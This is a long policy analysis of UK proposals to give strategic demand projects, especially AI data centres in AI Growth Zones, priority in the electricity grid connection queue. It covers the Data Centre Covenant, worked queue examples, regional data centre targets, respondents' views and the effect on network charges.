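Ofgem's check on NESO is fairly light, since a designation stands if Ofgem does not respond within 28 days. Losing the statement of effects may matter more. When NESO designates a project, it has to set out the consequences, which gives other developers in the area a chance to object if they would have to wait longer. Nobody would have to do this for a project on the government's list. In the March consultation, DESNZ accepted that projects without priority might face costs from delay, but it did not quantify them.

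Several safeguards would remain. The Secretary of State's direction would have to identify the project clearly and explain why it falls within a designated plan, and the government would have to publish details of the projects. NESO would still apply its normal tests for security of supply. A developer who lost out could ask a court to review the decision, but the court would consider only whether ministers had acted lawfully, not whether they had chosen the best project.

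If the government wanted to reserve capacity for a project that was not yet ready to apply, the Secretary of State would also have to confirm that they had considered the main legal objective they share with Ofgem, to protect energy consumers. The draft text does not require this confirmation when a direction only gives a project priority.

The draft also leaves some doubt about whether a project must be on the list. DESNZ wrote in the glossary that a designated document must identify every project that is to benefit, but the draft licence condition requires only an explanation of why the project is "in scope of" a designated plan. Under that wording, a plan that mentioned AI Growth Zones in general terms might support a direction for a data centre that nobody had named when Parliament considered the plan. Ministers could remove the doubt by using the glossary's definition in the licence.

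### Speed and scrutiny

DESNZ argues that it should use the new powers because the ordinary way of changing industry codes is too slow. This is a good argument for rewriting the rules directly.

It is a weaker argument for removing the checks on each project. NESO's 28-day consultation and Ofgem's 28 days take eight weeks in total, while some of the projects will not connect until the 2030s. NESO expects to open application windows only about twice a year, so the government could usually consult on a project before the next window closed. Eight weeks would matter mainly when a developer was about to take an investment abroad or a window was about to close.

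Accountability is a better reason to let ministers choose. NESO knows how to run an electricity system, but it has no special ability to judge whether a steelworks matters more to the country than a hospital. Ministers answer to Parliament for such decisions. Ofgem's main duty is to energy consumers, which would also be a narrow basis for rejecting a project that ministers wanted for health or national security reasons.

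A minister can make the final decision and still hear from the people it affects. Giving one project priority can delay another's connection, and the developer, council or housebuilder facing that delay may know things about the local network or the favoured project that officials do not. A short consultation with a published estimate of the effects would keep most of the speed of a ministerial decision. Ofgem could advise without having a veto.

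### The Connections Accelerator Service

DESNZ did not publish criteria for the list. In an annex called "Definition of Strategic Demand", it described how it chooses projects for the Connections Accelerator Service and said it was still considering how to designate specific projects. Some projects in the service would be eligible for priority if they were identified in a designated document. The way DESNZ chooses projects for the service is therefore the best available guide to the list, but ministers could use a different method.

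The service grew out of an informal "triage" arrangement in which officials helped a few flagship projects with their grid connections. DESNZ says that arrangement secured or safeguarded more than £35 billion of investment, but it did not show how much would have gone ahead anyway. The pilot includes data centres, factories, prisons and hospitals. One way to connect them sooner is to start with a small supply and increase it over time.

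Selection has three stages. To be considered, a project needs a relevant government department or a mayoral authority as its sponsor. DESNZ also considers nominations from the devolved governments. The sponsor fills in a standard form and is responsible for checking that the project is credible and the information is accurate. Sponsors can submit projects at any time and update them later.

DESNZ then scores the project from 1 to 4 on each relevant criterion and adds up the scores. It normally uses either the economic or the social criteria:

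- **Economic:** the amount of capital investment, the number of long-term jobs created or safeguarded, and how well the project's sector fits the government's Industrial Strategy.
- **Social:** how well the project fits one of the government's four "missions" other than growth, and how much difference it would make, including how critical the sponsoring department thinks it is.

Projects that fall into both groups receive a "holistic" score. DESNZ can also raise any project's score for national security reasons or in exceptional circumstances, such as a strong public interest.

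Projects that meet the minimum criteria go onto regional lists, which match the network companies' areas. DESNZ and the companies then consider what is feasible on the local network. Only a few projects can get help, because the companies have limited staff and resources.

DESNZ did not give the pass mark or any weights for the criteria. If each item counts equally, a project can score up to 12 points on the economic criteria but only 8 on the social ones. DESNZ would have to adjust for that before comparing a factory with a hospital, but did not explain how.

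The sponsor's position is also awkward, because a department or mayor that wants a project to succeed has to vouch for it, and a department's opinion counts towards the social score. DESNZ and the network companies provide some check on this, but developers cannot enter the process without a sponsor.

### Whether a housing site could qualify

The method does not exclude housing. The housing ministry or the local mayor could be a natural sponsor for a large site or a new town. DESNZ also included housing among the "vital projects" that speculative applications could hold up.

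The scoring suits housing less well. On the economic criteria, a new town would score well for capital investment. It might score reasonably well for long-term jobs if it included offices, shops and schools, but a site of mostly homes would create few permanent jobs. Neither would score highly for its sector, because housebuilding is not one of the eight priority sectors in the Industrial Strategy. An AI data centre would score better for its sector and highly for investment, but not highly for permanent jobs.

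Housing projects might also have difficulty meeting the social criteria, which cover all of the government's missions except growth. When the government set out its missions in 2024, it put its target of 1.5 million new homes in England under growth. The other four missions concerned clean energy, crime, opportunity and the NHS. A sponsor could argue that new homes support one of these, but the link would be indirect, so the sponsor might have to rely on a holistic score or on the extra points for exceptional public interest.

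A new town could therefore qualify if it had a determined sponsor, but a housing site would start at a disadvantage. DESNZ's four worked examples of how priority might operate covered an AI data centre, a port, a future AI Growth Zone and a steelworks, and none involved homes. A housing site on the list would probably also have to wait for the later rules on distribution networks, where homes normally connect.

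Adding a few new towns to the list would not settle the housebuilders' complaint. The list is for a small number of individual projects, and most homes are built on sites much too small to appear on it. Protecting those sites would require a rule for housing as a category, such as reserving a share of local grid capacity for homes.

### AI Growth Zones

AI Growth Zones are the only entries DESNZ firmly promised to include in the list. In a House of Commons Library briefing published on 23 November, *Data centres*, Clark (2026) counts five zones and describes them as places that can support data centres of more than 500 MW. By the end of January 2026, the government had announced zones in Culham (Oxfordshire), North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire (Scotland).

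The government estimates that the country needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, according to HM Treasury. Five zones at the minimum size of 500 MW each would provide 2.5 GW, or about 40% of that. To supply the rest, ministers would need larger zones, more zones, or many data centres elsewhere, which gives them a reason to put individual data centres on the list as well.

In November 2025 the government promised to manage speculative demand, which led to Ofgem's proposed fee and milestones. It also promised to free up and reserve capacity for the zones, which led to the March proposals on priority. Finally, it promised to work with Ofgem on options for developers in the zones to build their own high-voltage equipment. The two-kilometre limit now restricts what they can build.

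Because NESO's queue consists of projects rather than areas, the Secretary of State would have to identify a particular data centre in a zone to NESO before it could get priority in an application window. Reservation is more flexible, because the draft rules would let NESO hold capacity in an area before a developer had applied. Being in a zone would strongly qualify a data centre for priority, but ministers would still have to decide which data centres there received it and how much capacity each could have.

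### The Data Centre Covenant

The Data Centre Covenant of 28 October approaches the word "strategic" from another direction, by setting out how a data centre should behave in return for government help. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, describes it as part of a package in the Budget of the Chancellor, John Healey, that was meant to encourage data centres while keeping local communities on side. HM Treasury set five tests:

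- **Lower electricity bills:** data centres should pay for the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request.
- **Local communities:** places that host data centres should share in the rewards.
- **Environmental standards:** new sites should use energy and water efficiently and, where there is a practical use for it nearby, supply their waste heat.
- **Jobs and industry:** developers should create local jobs, pay for apprenticeships, prioritise British suppliers and contribute to British AI hardware.
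- **Security:** data centres should strengthen Britain's security.

The Covenant is voluntary. The government encourages all data centres to meet the Covenant's five tests, but a strategic data centre must meet them to qualify for extra help. The ordinary planning and environmental rules still apply to developers who do not want this help.

Some of the detailed requirements apply only to strategic data centres. Their developers must agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, promising "substantial investment" in local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres, on top of the payments that planning law already requires. Strategic sites should also report each year on their emissions and efficiency, how much energy and water they consume, how much of their waste heat is put to use, and whether they take part in flexibility services, in which users adjust their demand to help the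 grid. The government will only "strongly encourage" existing operators to do the same.

Most of the tests leave a good deal to judgement. In the sections on bills, communities and the environment, the only numerical standard is for "power usage effectiveness", the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. New sites should achieve 1.3 or lower, meaning no more than 0.3 units of energy go to cooling and other overheads for every unit that goes to computing. The proposal links the size of a "substantial" local investment to the size of the development but sets no amount. It also doesn't specify what evidence would make a request for grid capacity "credible", though a guarantee under Ofgem's proposed fee would be an obvious candidate.

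In return, strategic data centres would get help from what the government calls a "ministerial control centre", Alexander reports in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (The Ecologist, 2026). Clark also describes a higher tier of "exceptionally strategic" data centres, which could run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection.

Bot Mutiny found that the Covenant does not define "strategic", and the tests do not define it either. A strategic site has to meet them, but an ordinary site could meet them all without becoming strategic. It is also unclear whether a "strategic data centre" under the Covenant would automatically be a "strategic demand project" under the March proposals. Using one list for both would be simpler for NESO and developers.

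Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". That is fair for developers who do not want government help, but a grid connection several years earlier could be worth a lot to a developer, and the threat of losing it could be a real sanction. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* say faster connections could help developments go ahead, but warn that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment decisions. A developer cannot easily budget for a Local Benefit Plan without knowing how much the government expects or whether the site will qualify.

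The government opened a consultation the same day on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which applies to England. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027. The draft sets out criteria for planning decisions on data centres whose developers choose the national route for major infrastructure, in which a minister decides instead of the local council. Planning permission through that route would not in itself give a project priority in the grid queue.

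### What the government has decided since April 2026

DESNZ was due to publish its summary of responses to the March consultation by 8 July 2026. On 31 May the landing page of *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* still had the notice "We are analysing your feedback". A limited search in early December found no government response, no list of strategic demand projects and no statutory instrument designating one. The government has probably not published any of these, but the search could have missed them.

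Other documents from the autumn are consistent with this. Clark wrote in November that data centres in growth zones "will benefit" from faster connections, which suggests that priority was not yet in operation. The same briefing says the government had tried to improve matters by "prioritising strategically significant projects", which could be read as meaning that it was. The Covenant's offer of reserved and reallocated capacity shows that in October ministers still intended to carry out the main idea of the March proposals.

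The delay matters because, under the draft rules, a direction from the Secretary of State would count only if it reached NESO before an application window closed. If ministers missed that deadline, NESO would rank the demand projects in that window without any government priority, and a strategic project would have to wait for a later window to move ahead of the others. DLA Piper reported that in March NESO estimated the third quarter of 2026 might be the best time for the next window.

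## How priority would change the order of connection

A project on the government's list could benefit from priority at three points: when another project gives up its place in the queue, before it is ready to apply for a place of its own, and when NESO ranks a new batch of applications. In an annex to *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, DESNZ worked through four invented projects that connect to the transmission network, with dates it calls illustrative. DESNZ wrote much less about the projects that would be overtaken, though readers can work out some of their losses from the numbers.

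### Taking over a departing project's capacity

A project may leave the queue because its developer withdraws, which Ofgem's proposed fee is meant to encourage, or because it misses a deadline. Under the existing rules, NESO and the transmission owner then review the projects further back and offer the capacity NESO had reserved for it to the most suitable one. Their choice depends partly on the substation's layout, because a large customer normally connects through its own "bay", a set of switches and protective equipment, and a substation has room for a limited number of bays.

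Under the proposed rules, NESO would check whether the capacity suits a strategic project at the same location. If it does, NESO would invite that project to apply in the next application window for an earlier connection date. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, points out that a strategic project that already has a confirmed offer could use reallocation to bring its date forward.

DESNZ's example is "Project X", a 200 MW AI data centre that has been offered a connection in 2033 but wants one in 2029. Two other data centres are ahead of it at the same substation, a 200 MW one due in 2029 and a 100 MW one due in 2031. The larger of those two drops out.

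| | Date before the exit | Existing rules | With priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival data centre, 100 MW | 2031 | Probably 2029 | 2031 |
| Project X, first 100 MW | 2033 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Project X, second 100 MW | 2033 | 2033 | 2029 |

The existing rules would have given the rival an earlier connection date. Under priority, it keeps the date it already had, as does every other project in this example that isn't moved forward, and DESNZ notes that it "can still connect in 2031". DESNZ did not say what the rival's earlier date would have been. It would probably have been 2029, when the departing project's capacity was due to be ready, which is two years earlier than the rival would connect under priority.

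The example also doesn't explain why Project X gets nothing in 2029 under the existing rules, even though the departing project frees 200 MW and the rival needs only 100 MW. One possible reason is that the departing project had a single bay, which NESO could give to only one customer.

This detail affects whether priority speeds up connections overall or only changes who benefits. Connecting one megawatt one year sooner is a gain of one "megawatt-year". With priority, Project X gains 800 megawatt-years and the rival gains none. Under the existing rules as DESNZ describes them, each gains 200. Priority therefore doubles the total gain from 400 to 800, making much better use of the substation. If NESO could split the capacity, however, the existing rules would also produce a total of 800, including 200 for the rival, and priority would only transfer the rival's share to Project X.

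### Why the released capacity has to match

DESNZ changed this example within a day. In the first version of *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, the project leaving the queue was a 200 MW battery, and NESO would "automatically" give its capacity to the next suitable project. By 12 March, DESNZ had replaced the battery with a data centre and the automatic transfer with a review by NESO and the transmission owner.

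It did not explain the change, but batteries and data centres use the network differently. Operators can choose when to charge a battery and can send its power back to the grid, while a data centre draws heavily around the clock. A line that can serve a battery may therefore be unable to serve a data centre. For the same reason, removing priority from 300 GW of generation and storage under TMO4+ probably frees much less than 300 GW for projects that need to draw power.

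In the revised annex, DESNZ added a general warning that reallocation works best when the project dropping out is similar to the strategic one and reasonably close to it. For example, capacity freed by a data centre in west London would not help a Growth Zone in North Wales.

### A port that has to wait for somebody to leave

DESNZ uses the example of a port to show how priority could work over a longer period. The port applies for 50 MW in 2027, and NESO offers it a connection date of 2040. The port replaces its main equipment every ten years and must next do so in 2036. If it cannot get the power by then, it will have to buy equipment that doesn't run on electricity and keep it until 2046.

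The port therefore applies again in the next window, for 2036, and its strategic status puts it ahead of other projects at that substation. In 2028 a 60 MW data centre with a 2036 connection date drops out of the queue. NESO offers the port its 50 MW before anyone else, and the transmission owner brings forward the work needed to connect it.

Priority gives the port first claim on any suitable capacity that becomes free, but it does not create capacity. If the data centre had stayed in the queue, the port would still be waiting until 2040, however important ministers thought it was. The port is also lucky with the timing, because the data centre leaves eight years before the port needs the power. If the data centre left in 2035, the transmission owner would probably not have time to finish the work. The project that was next in line loses out, and DESNZ gave no details of it.

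DESNZ expects reallocation to be especially useful for connecting AI Growth Zones before 2030. That is plausible, since new lines and substations started now would mostly be finished after that. But reallocation will only help if enough data centres near the zones with early connection dates leave the queue. DESNZ had not published an estimate of how many projects would leave, and Energy UK asked what number the government expected and how it had reached it.

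### Holding capacity for a project that isn't ready

Reservation would start with an order from the Secretary of State, which would have to explain why the project cannot yet pass Gate 2. No other project would have to leave the queue first. NESO can already reserve capacity and connection points in certain cases, such as for seabed sites that the Crown Estate has yet to lease or cables linking Britain to other countries' grids. The draft rules would add strategic demand projects.

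In DESNZ's example, officials have found an area where the network could supply 500 MW in 2034. They know of an established data centre developer with credible plans for a large site there, but it has not secured any land or applied for a connection. The process then runs as follows:

1. The government announces in a designated document that it intends to create an AI Growth Zone in the area.
2. NESO reserves 500 MW and a connection point under a placeholder name, and treats the placeholder as though it had already passed Gate 2.
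3. The transmission owner starts building what the site will need. NESO provides the financial security for this work, which would normally come from the developer.
4. In 2028 the developer buys the land, applies in the next window and takes over the agreement from NESO, with all its liabilities.
5. The data centre connects in 2034, provided that it meets the usual deadlines.

Work on the network starts early, and the developer does not have to guarantee the cost until it owns the land. A good argument for this is that if a substation takes longer to build than a data centre, a transmission owner that waits for the developer to buy the land may deliver the power years after the data centre is finished.

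The developer might never arrive. NESO would then be responsible for the cost of work that nobody needed, and would probably have to recover it from other users of the network. Meanwhile, 500 MW, ten times what the port in the other example wanted, would have been unavailable to projects that were ready to use it.

A time limit would reduce this risk. NESO's existing reservations have an expiry date, and DESNZ says the new process would replicate the existing one. But the draft licence condition for government reservations doesn't set a time limit, although it would be simple to add one.

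Reservation also conflicts with the principle of "first ready and needed", because it gives a place to a project that has failed the readiness test. Foot Anstey noted that strategic projects could connect earlier than they otherwise would, even if they were less advanced than others. The conflict is smaller when several developers could use the reserved capacity, because at least one of them is likely to need it. In DESNZ's example, officials already have one company in mind, although the reservation is not formally in its name. The annex does not cover what would happen if a competitor bought suitable land in the zone first.

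Generators could be affected too. Energy UK asked how reserving capacity for strategic demand would affect the generation queue, including whether it would cause further delays. DESNZ's analysis did not cover this.

### Going first in a batch

Within a batch of applications, NESO ranks projects competing for capacity in the same part of the network. In DESNZ's example, the order normally depends on when each developer secured land rights. A strategic demand project would rank ahead of all demand projects without special status, as projects designated by NESO already can.

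In one example, a green steel plant needs 100 MW by 2033. It is one of seven demand projects seeking capacity in a congested area, where only the first three can connect before the area needs major reinforcement, which will take until 2038. The plant would normally be fifth in the queue and connect in 2038, but priority would move it to first place and allow it to connect in 2033.

DESNZ gave no dates for the other six projects, which the table labels with letters. Their dates in the table are inferred from the rule that only three can connect before 2038.

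| Project | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 2033 | 2nd, 2033 |
| B | 2nd, 2033 | 3rd, 2033 |
| C | 3rd, 2033 | 4th, 2038 |
| D | 4th, 2038 | 5th, 2038 |
| Steel plant | 5th, 2038 | 1st, 2033 |
| E | 6th, 2038 | 6th, 2038 |
| F | 7th, 2038 | 7th, 2038 |

Project C connects five years later, which is as much time as the steel plant gains. The other projects keep their dates, although three of them move down a place in the order. The annex does not mention Project C's delay.

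The inference assumes that the steel plant needs about as much capacity as the project it displaces. DESNZ gave a size only for the steel plant. If Project C needed much less than 100 MW, removing it might not free enough capacity, and Project B could also be delayed to 2038. If the network had spare capacity after the first three, Project C might still fit.

Project C would not lose a signed agreement, because NESO ranks the batch before it makes offers. But its developer must already have secured land rights to be in the batch, and has probably spent money on design and surveys. The developer might never find out that the project would otherwise have come third, since the draft rules do not require anyone to publish the effects of giving a project priority.

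Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on what Project C is. If it is a speculative data centre, the country loses very little by delaying it. If it is a factory or a hospital that nobody nominated for the list, the loss could be as large as the gain from the steel plant. The ranking cannot distinguish between these cases because it treats all projects without special status the same. A second named project in this batch would push Project B back to 2038, and three would take all the early places.

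### The costs and limits that DESNZ accepts

DESNZ accepted that some projects might face costs from delay, but it did not quantify those costs or the benefits of connecting strategic projects sooner. It said a separate analysis would do so.

DESNZ expected the net effect to be small enough for the government's "de minimis" regime, which requires less analysis of measures with minor effects. A few developers could still have large losses even if the net effect is small. In the steel example, one project gains five years and another loses five, which could nearly cancel out in a national total. An estimate of how many projects would be in Project C's position, and for how long, would be more useful to developers than the net figure.

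Energy UK agreed with the government's reasons for intervening but disagreed with its analysis of the effects. It considered the earlier assessment of TMO4+, which DESNZ had drawn on, out of date. It also pointed out that DESNZ had omitted distribution network operators from its table of affected groups, although they provide most demand connections.

A better place in the queue brings an earlier connection date only if the network company can build the necessary equipment sooner. If the steel plant's area had no room for any new project before 2038, coming first would not have brought its connection forward.

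DESNZ expected reservation and reallocation to have only "modest effects" at first. HSF Kramer suggests that being on the list may become critical to whether a new data centre can get a connection at all. Both could be right, because a short list would make little difference nationally but could decide who gets the early places in an area that has only a few.

### Why the transmission network comes first

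DESNZ started with the transmission network because NESO already has rules there that it can adapt. Those rules do not cover demand projects on the distribution networks. Distribution companies also do not tie connections to application windows, so they have no comparable batches in which to move a project to the front. DESNZ therefore proposed ranking projects within batches only on the transmission network, but hoped to extend reallocation and reservation to both networks.

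It described two ways of doing this. One is to bring some distribution projects into NESO's methodologies for reallocating and reserving capacity. NESO could then compare all the strategic projects that need capacity at the same grid supply point, whichever network they connect to. However, DESNZ would have to decide which distribution projects to include, and distribution companies and NESO would have to coordinate their offers.

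The other option is a parallel process for distribution projects, independent of NESO's methodologies. This might suit local networks better, but it would still need a rule for capacity that the distribution and transmission networks share. If a strategic hospital on the distribution network and a strategic data centre on the transmission network both needed the last 50 MW at a substation, separate processes could allocate the same capacity to both.

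Until DESNZ settles this, the data centre in that example could get priority and the hospital could not, even if ministers had put both on the list. The same gap could affect many electric vehicle charging hubs, which often connect to the local network. A large project that could connect to either network would have a reason to choose the transmission network.

Energy UK supported a clear framework for prioritising projects across both the transmission and distribution networks, but insisted that the reforms should not force all demand projects into a process like the one for generators. One way to satisfy both requests would be to apply the framework only to the larger distribution projects, which are more likely to affect the transmission network.

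### Regional targets for data centres

Priority would help chosen projects of any type, but the regional targets in Proposal 3 would apply only to data centres, whether or not they are on the list. A national data centre strategy would set those targets.

DESNZ did not give figures or explain exactly how NESO would apply them. If the system worked like the one for generators, and a region had a target of 1 GW but applications for 3 GW, NESO would give confirmed dates to projects within the target and push back the other 2 GW.

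DESNZ saw two main advantages. Steering data centres towards spare capacity might avoid some expensive reinforcement and spread the economic benefits around the country. Targets could also free capacity for other strategic projects, because NESO would push back data centres that were "highly unlikely to progress".

The case for regional targets is stronger as a way to steer projects to particular places than as a way to remove unlikely projects. The targets depend on a project's location and how much capacity the region needs, not on whether the developer has customers and money, which Ofgem's milestones are meant to check. A well-financed data centre in a popular region could therefore lose its place in the queue while a weaker one elsewhere kept its own. DESNZ promised to consider protections for viable projects at an advanced stage, but did not define "advanced".

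How well the targets work will also depend on the accuracy of the forecasts behind them. Foot Anstey compared the proposal with the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan and thought a strategy could send investors strong signals if its assumptions and data were correct. Getting them right may be harder for data centres than for power stations. The government can estimate how much electricity a region will use, but the best location for a data centre also depends on its customers, its fibre connections and how quickly it has to respond to requests.

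The first application window would open without the targets, giving developers who doubt their sites would fit a future target a reason to apply early and hope to be protected later. Ofgem's fee could discourage some of them, but probably not those with enough money and a real customer.

Energy UK was also concerned that if the government reforms connections before it publishes the data centre strategy, many large sites could secure connection dates without designs that help the wider energy system. For example, a site that has not planned to supply its waste heat to nearby buildings may find it too difficult or expensive to do so later. Energy UK therefore wanted better coordination with the national and regional plans for energy infrastructure, which were running late.

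When asked whether regional targets would be effective, Energy UK answered "neither agree nor disagree" and said the proposal was not detailed enough for it to support. It added that other developers could see priority for data centres as unfair, and that strict conditions might help to justify that priority. The concern about unfairness applies more to the list than to the targets, since targets would also hold data centres back. It would apply to the targets if the government used them to reserve capacity for data centres and so kept other kinds of project from using it.

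### What respondents thought of priority

Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) lists the lack of any way to prioritise strategic demand as one of three problems that the reforms had to solve. DESNZ proposed three mechanisms to solve it, but Energy UK again answered "neither agree nor disagree" when asked whether they would get strategic projects connected faster.

One of its main reasons was that the selection criteria leave out a project's effect on the energy system and the environment. Two data centres could offer the same investment and number of jobs, and so get the same economic score. One might be near wind farms that often have to reduce their output because the network cannot carry it, and the other in a congested area where it would add to the strain. The first would be better for the grid, but the published scoring would not reflect that. Energy UK suggested prioritising projects in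 areas with surplus renewable power, or in dense urban areas that could use their waste heat.

DESNZ acknowledged in its analysis that bringing demand forward could help the network if the project was flexible and in the right place, but could trigger upgrades if the area was already congested. It considered the outcome too uncertain to estimate. Even if DESNZ cannot produce a national total, it could assess each project's effect on the network, which makes it harder to justify leaving that effect out of the scoring.

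Energy UK also found gaps between the government's policies. Ministers choose "strategic" hydrogen plants for financial support through competitive rounds, but a plant that wins a contract gets no priority for a grid connection. Energy UK argued that demand projects with government contracts should get some priority, as generators with such contracts do. This would prevent ministers from supporting a plant that then waits years for power, but it would also make the priority list longer and each place on it less valuable.

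It also asked how local plans would influence the choice of projects and how communities could take part. It described the existing selection of sites for AI Growth Zones as opaque. Its published response gave no view on the draft rules, so its neutral answers do not imply approval of the legal text.

In its response (2026), the energy company Uniper also said that the route to strategic status was unclear for projects outside the government's favoured programmes, the Connections Accelerator Service and the AI Growth Zones. It warned that the proposals could therefore harm important projects that need a timely connection, and asked for a clear definition of a strategically important project. In the steel example, a project in third place could lose five years if its developer had no clear way to ask for the same status as the steel plant.

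## The economic case for data centres, and the effect on bills

Giving one project priority can delay another by years, so the case for the March proposals depends on what the country gains from connecting a data centre sooner. DESNZ did not quantify that gain. The government has made its case mainly in its papers on AI, where it cites national security, economic growth and the risk that investors will build abroad.

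### The case for building in Britain

In the Data Centre Covenant, HM Treasury argued that AI is becoming integral to the NHS, defence and other critical services, which should not depend entirely on computing abroad. If computing became scarce worldwide, a country with its own data centres would have more options. Some commercial uses also need a data centre nearby. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then led on AI policy, gave driverless vehicles and high-frequency trading as examples in its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* goes further, warning that without enough infrastructure Britain could rapidly lose its ability to use AI securely.

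The investment argument is the most relevant to priority, because an earlier connection could decide whether Britain gets a data centre at all. Developers can often choose another country, whereas a hospital or housing estate that has to wait for power will still open in Britain. According to the Greater London Authority, new data centres in London may wait 7 to 13 years for a connection, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets. DSIT expected Britain's share of the largest technology companies' worldwide spending on data centres to fall from about 9% to 5% by 2030.

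However, if customers can buy the same computing from Spain, the project probably isn't essential to national security. DSIT expected the whole public sector to need only about 0.2 GW of AI computing in 2030. Banks and other private companies also handle sensitive data, but the government accepted in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* that allied countries can and will do some of the work. DSIT also noted that a foreign-owned data centre in Britain could still give foreigners access to sensitive information. The security argument is therefore stronger for prioritising data centres with particular customers and safeguards than for prioritising data centres in general.

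Some investors may go abroad even if Britain offers them an earlier connection, because it would not make British electricity cheaper. Clark cites a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States, and more than in other European markets.

### Where the 6 GW figure comes from

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* estimated in July 2025 that Britain will need 6 GW by 2030, and DSIT outlined the calculation in the annex. DSIT had commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to model supply and demand. McKinsey estimated how much each industry would spend on generative AI and converted that spending into power demand. For consumers, it multiplied the number of daily exchanges with chatbots by the computing each exchange needs. It then added the training of AI models, other AI work and ordinary computing,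 such as websites and databases.

In McKinsey's medium scenario, demand grows from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030. The low and high scenarios give 5.1 GW and 8.5 GW for 2030. DSIT called the analysis preliminary and said it was not an agreed government forecast.

McKinsey's 6.3 GW covers all computing, but HM Treasury has since used the figure for AI alone, writing in October 2026 that the country would need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity. Judging by DSIT's growth rate for ordinary computing, AI accounts for only about 4.5 GW of the medium scenario in 2030. However, McKinsey left out any significant growth in training the most advanced models in Britain, and such growth would add to demand.

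Forecasts of supply vary widely too. DSIT's headline forecast for Britain was 3.3 GW in 2030 without government intervention. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* put the total at 4.9 GW, based on the planning status of projects. Oxford Economics' *The UK’s data centre boom* counted 2.9 GW already open and another 6.2 GW due by 2030, which would exceed the government's target if developers built all of it.

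DSIT also charted a medium scenario in which connection delays end and supply reaches about 5.3 GW in 2030, 2 GW more than in its headline forecast. The gap suggests that connection delays seriously constrain the industry, although DSIT did not explain the gap and other assumptions may account for part of it.

McKinsey's figures count only the power that computing equipment uses. If new sites only just met the Covenant's efficiency standard, 6 GW of equipment would draw up to 7.8 GW from the grid, or about 11% of the 73 GW that data centres in the queue have requested. The government's estimate therefore supports helping a small number of data centres connect quickly, but not most of those in the queue.

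### Value added and jobs

Data centres' contribution to the economy is hard to measure because official statistics do not treat them as a separate industry. techUK estimates their gross value added, the value of what they produce minus the goods and services they buy in, at £4.7 billion a year. Clark explains that this figure is based on an average from international studies. techUK considers it an underestimate because its count of about 450 data centres is probably too low. Averages from other countries could also be too high or too low for Britain.

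An industry of that size would make up about 0.16% of the economy, while data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity. Other heavy users of power, such as steelworks, would also make up a smaller share of the economy than of electricity use. Still, data centres' direct output is a weak argument for giving them scarce grid capacity.

Their record on permanent jobs is even weaker. Clark cites a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, which could house up to ten data centres and is expected to create 400 full-time jobs on site. The table compares it with the government's claim for the whole AI Growth Zone programme and a developer's claim for Ravenscraig, a former steelworks in Scotland, taken from Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans*.

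| | Investment | Jobs claimed | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyth | £10bn | 400 on site | £25m |
| All AI Growth Zones | Up to £100bn | More than 10,000 | About £10m |
| Ravenscraig | £3.9bn | 2,837 supported once open | £1.4m |

The job figures are not all counted the same way. The Blyth figure covers only permanent staff on the site. A job "supported" by Ravenscraig may be at a supplier or a local shop, and the government did not say how many of its 10,000 jobs would last beyond construction. Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years. Ravenscraig's developer expected 4,145 jobs a year during construction.

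Jobs per MW matter more than jobs per pound, because most of the money is private and grid capacity is scarce. Clark does not give Blyth's capacity, but at Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per MW, £10 billion would build about 1,050 MW. The campus would then provide roughly 0.4 permanent jobs per MW. Ravenscraig would support about five jobs per MW, though this uses its developer's wider count of jobs.

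In *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests*, the government said its reforms would prioritise projects that "deliver growth and jobs". Data centres bring investment, but DSIT warned that the largest technology companies often import equipment and staff, which reduces the local benefit. Councils in England will also gain, because they can keep all the growth in business rates in AI Growth Zones for 25 years, worth perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. But a data centre that creates one job for every few MW is hard to justify on employment grounds if it delays a factory's grid connection.

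The best reply is that most of the benefit goes to the companies that use the computing. DSIT cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that widespread use of AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points. Even a tenth of that would be worth about £4.5 billion to the UK in the first year, nearly as much as techUK's figure for the whole data centre industry, and the gains would accumulate.

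This is a good argument for ensuring that British companies can get computing, but it doesn't show that the computing must be in Britain. An accountancy firm in Leeds gets much the same benefit from an AI system whether the data centre is in Wales or Ireland. Neither DSIT nor DESNZ estimated the relevant gain, which is the extra value of having the capacity in Britain, or of having it sooner.

### How a new user affects network charges

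Data centres could also benefit other people by sharing the cost of the grid. Ofgem decides how much revenue the network companies may collect from users over a period of years. Most of the cost is for lines and substations, and it doesn't depend on how much electricity they carry. If a new user needs no extra equipment, the same cost is spread over more electricity and everyone pays less per unit.

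Suppose a region's electricity network costs £200 million a year and carries 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh). One MWh is the energy that a 1 MW load uses in an hour. A new 100 MW data centre runs at an average of 80% of its capacity, which adds 0.7 million MWh a year. It could either use spare capacity on the network or need new lines that add £20 million to the yearly cost.

| | Cost to recover | Electricity carried | Charge per MWh | Household using 2.5 MWh a year |
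|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £200m | 10.0m MWh | £20.00 | £50.00 |
| Spare capacity | £200m | 10.7m MWh | £18.69 | £46.73 |
| New lines | £220m | 10.7m MWh | £20.56 | £51.40 |

The break-even point is £14 million, which is what the data centre would pay in charges at the old rate. Other users gain if the new lines cost less than that each year and lose if they cost more. If the developer paid the full £20 million separately, households would get the lower charge even though the network had grown. Real charges are more complicated, partly because households pay some network costs as a fixed daily amount.

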